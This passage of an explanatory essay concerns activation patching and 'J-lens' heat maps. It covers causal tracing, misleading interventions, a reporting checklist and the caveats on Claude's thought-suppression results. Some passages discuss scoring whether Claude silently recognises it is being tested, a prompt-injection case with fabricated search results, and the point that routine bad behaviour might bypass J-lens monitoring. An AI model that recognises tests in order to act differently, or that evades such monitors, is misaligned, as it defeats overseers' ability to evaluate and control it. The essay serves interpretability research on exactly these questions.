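If the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer from 70% to 5%, and restoring one state raises it to 35%, the cell's value is 30 points. In tests with 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, noise lowered this probability by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points.

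Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. They then changed the facts the model recalled by editing the weights of one such block. Each value in their map comes from a change in one place, so the map, unlike a readout, tests whether position matters.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) challenged the idea that a causal-tracing map shows where to edit a model. Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, an open model, and compared the success of each edit with the causal-tracing result. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing did not locate the fact. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing effect did, although the tracing effect was related to success for one type of edit.

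The tracing results can still be correct, because an edit can insert a new answer after the point where the model normally retrieves the old one. But a bright cell in a causal-tracing map is not necessarily the best place to change the behaviour, or the only place where the fact is stored.

The direction of the test matters as well. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* that restoring a state and removing it answer different questions. The next table shows what happens if the answer depends on information at two positions:

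| How the model uses the two positions | Restore one in a damaged run | Remove one from a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | The answer returns | The answer stays |
| It needs both | The answer does not return | The answer is lost |

If either of two token positions is enough to produce the model's answer, a map made by restoring one position at a time would show two bright cells, while a map made by removing one at a time would show two dark ones. Both maps would be correct. A researcher with only one of them cannot conclude that a dark position is irrelevant.

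### How the choice of patch changes the map

Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested several of these choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They compared adding noise to a subject's name with replacing the name with another of the same number of tokens, which keeps the input an ordinary sentence. On factual questions, adding noise produced a much clearer peak in the middle feed-forward layers than replacing the name did. Some of the peak in a causal-tracing map may therefore come from the noise.

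The choice of output measure can also hide a component's effect. If noise has already lowered the probability of the right answer almost to zero, restoring a component that works against that answer cannot lower it much further, so the component's cell looks neutral. The logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong answer can still fall, so measuring this difference can reveal such a component.

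Restoring several neighbouring layers at once also produced higher peaks than the sum of the single-layer effects. Meng and colleagues had restored ten layers at a time in their maps of feed-forward and attention blocks. A bright cell in these maps therefore covers several layers, and its value may not apply to any one of them. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the name instead of adding noise, and measuring logit differences.

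### Interventions that create their own route

Swapping a single direction is more precise than replacing a whole state, but it can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Suppose a model turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, ignoring the first. The second number is always zero. An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and the output 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and the output 5.

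A researcher now patches the first state with the second along the direction (1, 1, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. The model normally uses the third number, which has not changed, so the direction only appears to carry the input. The patch used the difference in the first number, which the model ignores, to activate the second number, which normally has no effect.

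J-lens directions could cause a similar problem because they come from effects on the output. In this small model, the corresponding direction would be (0, 2, 1). Patching along it gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and again changes the output to 5. The second number, which the model never uses in practice, accounts for 3.2 of the increase of 4. Real models are not this simple, so the example shows how a swap could mislead but not how often it does.

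One remedy is to change the state only in ways that occur naturally, as Gurnee and colleagues did in a follow-up to the arithmetic experiment. To replace 21 with another number, they added to the state, one layer at a time, the average difference in state between prompts whose first step gave that number and prompts whose first step gave 21. Replacing 21 changed the answer only when done around 71% of the way through the model, replacing 42 did so around 79%, and replacing the final result worked only in the last few layers. The J-lens had shown the three numbers at the same depths. This is strong evidence for the order of the layers, and a similar experiment with positions could test the columns.

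Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions in GPT-2 Small on a task about names and in GPT-2 XL on factual recall. They also linked the problem to fact editing, which may help explain why Hase and colleagues could change facts in layers where tracing had not located them. Wu and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept, and attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

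The search for a direction can also be too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any model can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between the model's internal states and the algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complex. In the paper's experiments, even language models with random weights passed the intervention test perfectly on a task about names. A successful swap is therefore more convincing if the researchers fixed the direction in advance, as with a J-lens word, than if they searched for one that changed the answer.

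## How should these heat maps be reported?

Readers can tell whether researchers chose a keyword or a direction in advance only if the researchers report it. The same is true of the layers, the cut-off and most of the other choices behind a heat map, because the finished grid looks equally clean whatever the researchers chose.

### A reporting checklist

Researchers can fit all of the following into a long caption or a short appendix.

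| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| How and when the researchers chose the keywords | Readers mistake words picked from the readout for a successful prediction |
| The full list of keywords, including those that stayed dark | A few bright rows look typical when they are the best of hundreds |
| The readout, the layers and the rule for merging them | Readers mistake one good layer for a signal that lasts through the model |
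| The cut-off, and the result with at least one other cut-off | A pattern that depends on one arbitrary number looks solid |
| The ends and spacing of one colour scale for all compared panels | The same shade stands for different values in different panels |
| A separate mark, such as hatching, for missing values | Readers mistake "not measured" for "zero" |
| Results for control words and control texts | Readers credit the text with a pattern that any words or any text would produce |
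| The number of texts and the spread of results between them | One striking example looks like the rule |
| Results on new prompts | Readers mistake a fit to the original examples for a general finding |
| The values behind the colours, with the prompts and code | Nobody else can check the figure or redraw it with other choices |

The first item can be a single sentence, ideally "We chose these 12 words before running the model." "We chose these 12 words from the readouts of prompts 1 to 6, and the figure shows prompts 7 to 40" is nearly as good, because the prompts used to choose the words are separate from those used to test them.

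The best control text differs from the main one only in what the row is supposed to track. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude messages from a user who had taken either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose of the painkiller, or 8,000 mg. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the J-lens showed "safe" and "safely" for the standard dose, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the larger one. The standard-dose message makes it unlikely that "dangerous" appears whenever medicine is mentioned.

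Researchers can also build control words into the score. To measure whether Claude recognised a test, the same team took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". If something at one position raises the log-probabilities of all these words equally, the score stays the same.

The spread should cover different wordings of the prompt as well as different texts. In one experiment, the team asked models to count the characters in a line silently, using several versions of the instruction. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that were correct ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording, so a heat map based on a single wording could have come from either end of that range.

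Gurnee and colleagues released their prompts and the code for the J-lens, so others can repeat the experiments on open models. But outsiders cannot recompute the cells for Claude, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. They can check a heat map of a closed model only if the researchers release the values. A file covering ten keywords, 200 positions and 25 layers would hold only 50,000 numbers per text.

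### A ladder of claims

Even a fully documented grid can have a caption that claims too much. The example claims below, ordered by strength, concern the word "damn", which appeared in Claude's readout after Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about a concept.

| Step | Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Damn" ranked in the top 5 here | The readout at a stated layer and position |
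| 2 | The instruction makes "damn" rank higher | Lower ranks under other instructions, and no similar rise for control words |
| 3 | The state favours saying "damn" | The model says "damn" more often when researchers copy this state into other prompts than when they copy control states |
| 4 | The model uses "damn" | Removing the word's direction changes later behaviour, while removing control directions does not |
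| 5 | "Damn" is a response to the failure | Under the same instruction, the word appears when suppression fails but not when it succeeds |
| 6 | The model noticed its failure | All of the above, and the model can use the signal, for example to report which of its attempts failed |

Step 3 needs its own evidence because a J-lens score relies on averages from other texts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this link in their experiment with sports and other categories. They ranked ten possible answers twice, by J-lens score just before the answer and by output score. The two rankings usually agreed closely, and more so in later layers.

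Steps 4 and 5 do not depend on each other, because "Damn" could be a response to the failure without affecting what Claude does later, or could affect Claude's behaviour without being related to the failure.

Researchers often claim more than their methods support, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Language models rated up to 186 claims from interpretability papers by comparing the level of each claim with the level of its evidence, with observation ranked below intervention. Four of the models judged that 34% to 51% of the claims went beyond their evidence. Agreement between the models was only moderate, at 0.52 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the true rate is uncertain.

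The same study includes a checklist with three common errors, each of which has a counterpart in heat maps:

- Claiming a cause from a probe alone is like writing "Claude uses this concept" under a bright row.
- Claiming to have found "the" circuit without testing alternatives is like calling a bright column "the point where Claude decides" without testing other columns.
- Claiming generality from one kind of text is like writing "Claude represents deception this way" after testing only coding prompts.

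Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a rule for causal claims. Researchers should state that the claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were wrong. Lin and Liu audited ten papers, which they chose deliberately, and found no section devoted to such assumptions. Two human coders also found none in a second audit of 30 papers. Some of Lin and Liu's other counts depended on the coding rules.

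For the prompt about the animal that spins webs, such a statement could read:

> We claim that Claude uses "spider" to find the number of legs. Our evidence is that swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. We assume that the swap changes only the animal and acts through a route the model normally uses. We tested the first assumption with swaps of the same size between unrelated words. If the second assumption is false, Claude can use "spider" in this way but may not normally do so.

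### Did Claude notice that it had failed?

The 40 concepts in the thought-suppression experiment were 30 famous names, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and ten common nouns. The model copied the unrelated sentence perfectly in every trial, both before and after assistant training, so the written text cannot explain any difference between the two versions' readouts.

| Word in the J-lens's top 5 | Told not to think about the concept, before assistant training | Told not to think about the concept, after assistant training | Told to think about the concept, either version |
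|---|---|---|---|
| Any word beginning with "fail" | 17% of trials | 93% | 0% |
| "damn" | 30% | 82% | 0% |
| The concept itself | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

A trial counts if the word entered the top five at any token of the sentence, in any sampled layer from 38% to 92% of the model's depth. With about ten tokens and 14 layers, a word had roughly 140 chances per trial. The 93% is a share of trials, and because one hit is enough for a trial to count, the heat map of a counted trial could be almost entirely dark. The number of chances does not explain the difference between the instructions, because it was the same for both.

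Chance differences between concepts are also unlikely to explain the gap. If each concept supplied one trial, the 95% interval is about 80% to 97% for the 93% figure and about 9% to 32% for the 17% figure. For "damn", the intervals are about 68% to 91% and 18% to 45%. These intervals do not cover variation between sentences, because the team used only one sentence.

These results support the first two steps of the ladder well, at least for these prompts. The team tentatively interprets the words as a trace of metacognition, which is a stronger claim because it implies that the model monitors its own thinking. They call this interpretation more speculative than their other two results on self-monitoring because they have not shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, produced the words.

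The experiment cannot separate these explanations because suppression nearly always failed, leaving almost no successful trials for comparison. The trials that told the model to think about the concept rule out the simpler explanation that the concept itself brings up "damn", since the concept was just as common in them. But a ban on a thought could bring up words about failure whether or not the model breaks it. One of the team's instructions in a related experiment was "whatever you do, do not think about X", and stories that begin with such a warning often end in failure.

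A better test would use an instruction that sometimes works. Telling Claude that a concept is irrelevant keeps it out of the readout more often than forbidding it, so the same wording could produce both successes and failures. With invented numbers, the two explanations predict different rates of "damn":

| Explanation | Trials where the concept appears | Trials where it stays out |
|---|---|---|
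| "Damn" is a response to the failure | 80% | 10% |
| "Damn" is a response to the instruction | 80% | 80% |

The researchers could then cause the success or failure themselves. If "damn" disappeared when they removed the concept's direction, but not when they removed an unrelated direction, the failure would be the more likely cause. They could also forbid something Claude can easily avoid, such as writing in capital letters. If "damn" appeared even though Claude obeyed, the ban alone would be enough to produce it.

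The team's experiment on preferences has controls of this kind. They asked Claude to choose between two options, then forced its answer to begin with the one it liked less. Right after the forced choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens. It appeared much less when they forced Claude's preferred option, a wrong statement about somebody else's preference, or a factual error. Forcing an answer, or forcing a false one, therefore does not explain the result. Claude still argued for the forced option in 88% of cases, so "BUT" is not evidence that an objection influenced its answer.

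Experiments on other models give another reason for caution. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports that even models with one billion parameters or fewer represent a concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The gap shows no clear trend with model size, which the researchers take as a sign of a simpler attention mechanism rather than metacognition. However, they measured the concept itself and not words such as "damn", so their result does not directly test the claim that Claude noticed its failure.

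*Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* adds a control prompt that only asks the model to write the sentence. The control matters because even an instruction not to think about a concept contains the concept's name. Comparing only the instructions to think and not to think about the concept can show which one makes it stronger, but not whether either pushes it below its normal level.

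### An overstated caption and an accurate one

People leave out the caveat about "damn" when they retell the result. In their introduction, Gurnee and colleagues describe the word as appearing when the model fails to suppress a forbidden thought, without mentioning that the instruction could be the cause. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to respond as outside experts, also omit the caveat. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they cite the appearance of "damn" after failed suppression as similar to human error monitoring. People often copy a figure together with its caption, so researchers should put the main caveat in the caption.

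An overstated caption for the results might read:

> Claude notices when it fails to control its thoughts. The bright cells show the moment when it curses its own failure.

An accurate one is longer:

> **Failure words appear after an instruction not to think about a concept.** Rates are the share of trials in which a word ranked in the J-lens's top 5 at any token of the sentence, in any sampled layer from 38% to 92% of the model's depth (40 concepts, one sentence). The rate for words beginning with "fail" was 17% before assistant training and 93% after it. The rate for "damn" was 30% before and 82% after. The rates for both were 0% when the instruction was to think about the concept. The concept itself appeared in nearly every trial, so these results cannot separate a response to failure from a response to the instruction.

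"Notices" in the first caption is a claim at step 6, but the evidence supports only step 2. "The moment" implies that the position matters, but the count includes a word anywhere in the sentence. "Curses" adds an emotion that nobody measured. The first caption also omits that the model sometimes produced the same words before assistant training.

If the figure shows a single trial, the caption should also explain how the researchers picked it. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the result with the Golden Gate Bridge, showing the readout at two tokens, and disclose that they chose the layer separately for each panel. This is reasonable for an illustration, but comparing how strongly the two versions of the model favour "damn" would require the same layer and colour scale in both panels.

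### When another chart works better

The thought-suppression results are a few percentages, so a table is enough. In a heat map, readers would have to estimate these percentages from shades, and people read shades less accurately than positions on a line.

A line chart suits a few keywords tracked across layers or along a long text. The reader can see when each word rises and compare heights directly. For ranks, the vertical axis should be logarithmic, with rank 1 at the top. The interactive J-lens viewer uses line charts for pinned words because the order in which they rise is often what matters. With more than about five words, the lines start to overlap too much to follow.

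A dot plot works better than a heat map for comparing groups of texts, because it can show every text as well as the average. In their count of deception words, Gurnee and colleagues used a dot for each prompt and a bar for the mean. This lets the reader see whether a high mean comes from most of the prompts or from only two or three extreme ones.

The team also plotted the full distributions of their test-recognition score for 16 sets of evaluations and two sets of ordinary use. Twelve of the evaluations scored higher than coding sessions, but only ten scored higher than ordinary chats. A heat map of a single blackmail evaluation, which was among the highest scorers, would not have shown that six evaluations scored no higher than ordinary chats.

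A heat map is better than a line chart when there are many keywords and positions and the finding is how the cells are arranged. The grid of word lists has 80 rows and about as many columns. A line chart of the same data would have 80 overlapping lines, and the four square blocks would be much harder to see. Researchers can still add a line chart below the heat map to show how many words were present at each comma.

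### Hypotheses or conclusions?

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers the J-lens clearly useful for coming up with possible explanations of strange model behaviour, but less so for checking them. In one of the original study's examples, Claude read fabricated search results, and "fake" and "injection" appeared in the readout. Nanda writes that on first reading he would not have thought that the model saw a prompt injection, so the readout supplied a useful hypothesis. A researcher could check it by removing the suspicious parts of the search results and seeing whether Claude's behaviour changes.

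The test-recognition score shows why bright cells are better treated as leads than as conclusions. Gurnee and colleagues compared the score with descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder, which flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts as signs that Claude had silently recognised a test. The J-lens score was higher at a flagged position than at an unflagged one about 85% of the time.

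The 85% figure can mislead because flagged positions are rare. A cut-off that caught 74% of the flagged positions and 20% of the others would fit that figure. It would pick out about 150 flagged positions and 18,800 unflagged ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would match the autoencoder's. Some of the rest could still be correct, because the autoencoder can miss cases too. An auditor could use such alarms to decide which transcripts to read first, but not to report how often Claude recognises a test.

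Agreement between two readouts is evidence for a hypothesis, but weaker evidence if both can make the same mistakes. Nanda points out that the autoencoder and the J-lens both rely on the structure of the model's word vectors. If the J-lens suggested that a model had recognised a test, he would become only moderately more confident that it had.

He also hopes to see the J-lens in Anthropic's future model cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. The checklist would matter even more there, because most readers cannot run the tests themselves. If a model card showed bright cells for "fake" in one evaluation, readers would need to know how many other transcripts the company examined and how often "fake" appears in ordinary use.

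A dark grid in a model card would not show that a model is safe. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring the J-lens is enough to catch a dangerous plan. Bad behavior that training has made routine might bypass the words the lens reads, and the key idea in a plan might not have a single-token name.

When the automated auditing agent cites a readout as evidence, its instructions require it to quote the line for a specific layer word for word, so that somebody else can find it. This rule would also help human auditors. In one transcript, the agent saw "reward", "contestant" and "rejection" and described them as weak, ambiguous evidence that Claude had recognised a test. That is a better report than "Claude knew it was being tested", even though the benchmark gave the agent a low score for the transcript.

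A heat map can support a conclusion about the readout if the researchers fixed their choices in advance and used good controls. For example, the grid of word lists supports the conclusion that words from a category enter the top 25 together. A conclusion about what the model uses or detects needs stronger evidence.

### When to use mental words

Dehaene and Naccache defend mental vocabulary because they see consciousness as a matter of function. In their view, information is conscious if it is available to the whole system for report, reasoning and control. They add self-monitoring as a second requirement for a conscious machine. On this definition, researchers can test whether a mental word applies to a machine without first settling whether the machine feels anything. Looking inside a model also answers part of the objection that fluent text fools people into seeing a mind. They still list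 major differences between Claude and humans, including that Claude has no body and no lasting memories of its conversations.

Mental vocabulary can also help researchers decide what to test. Gurnee and colleagues based many of their experiments on global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness in which a limited set of information becomes available to many parts of the brain. Nanda agrees that the theory seemed to make useful predictions, but warns that people can easily read too much into matches between a theory and results after the fact.

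Others accept some of these words and question the rest. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, writing in the *External commentary*, distinguish three claims about what the J-lens has found:

1. Some of the model's internal representations are available for report and reasoning.
2. These representations form a single connected stream.
3. The stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, in which specialised modules all receive the same information.

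They find strong support for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second, and note that features of the third may not hold even in humans. They remain very uncertain whether Claude has any subjective experience. Hugging Face also thinks it is premature to call the route through the J-lens words "conscious", although it sees a resemblance to information that people can report and reason with.

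The practical problem with mental words is that readers add meanings that the researchers never tested. "Noticed" suggests a self that was paying attention, and "damn" suggests that it was annoyed. A ban on such words would not solve this, because "the state favours tokens associated with failure" is hard to read and can hide a real finding. Researchers can instead use a mental word when it makes a prediction that a plain description of the readout does not, and when the model passes the test:

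| Mental description | What it adds to "the word ranked highly" | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude has "spider" in mind | The concept affects what Claude does next | Swapping the concept changes the answer |
| Claude plans a rhyme | A later word affects the words before it | Swapping the planned rhyme changes the earlier words too |
| Claude noticed its failure | The state responds to the failure, and Claude can use this information | "Damn" follows failures but not successful suppression, and Claude can report which attempts failed |
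| Claude is annoyed | One state affects many kinds of behaviour in the way annoyance does | Adding the state changes Claude's behaviour in tasks unrelated to the word "damn" |

Claude passes the first test, as the swap with "ant" showed. It also passes the second, because changing the planned rhyme in one poem switched the ending between "the coming fight" and "the morning light", which changed the word before the rhyme as well. Nanda's team could not reproduce the poetry result on Qwen, so a caption about planning should name the model. The thought-suppression experiment did not include the third or fourth test, so its caption should describe failure words without claiming that the model noticed its failure or felt annoyed about it.
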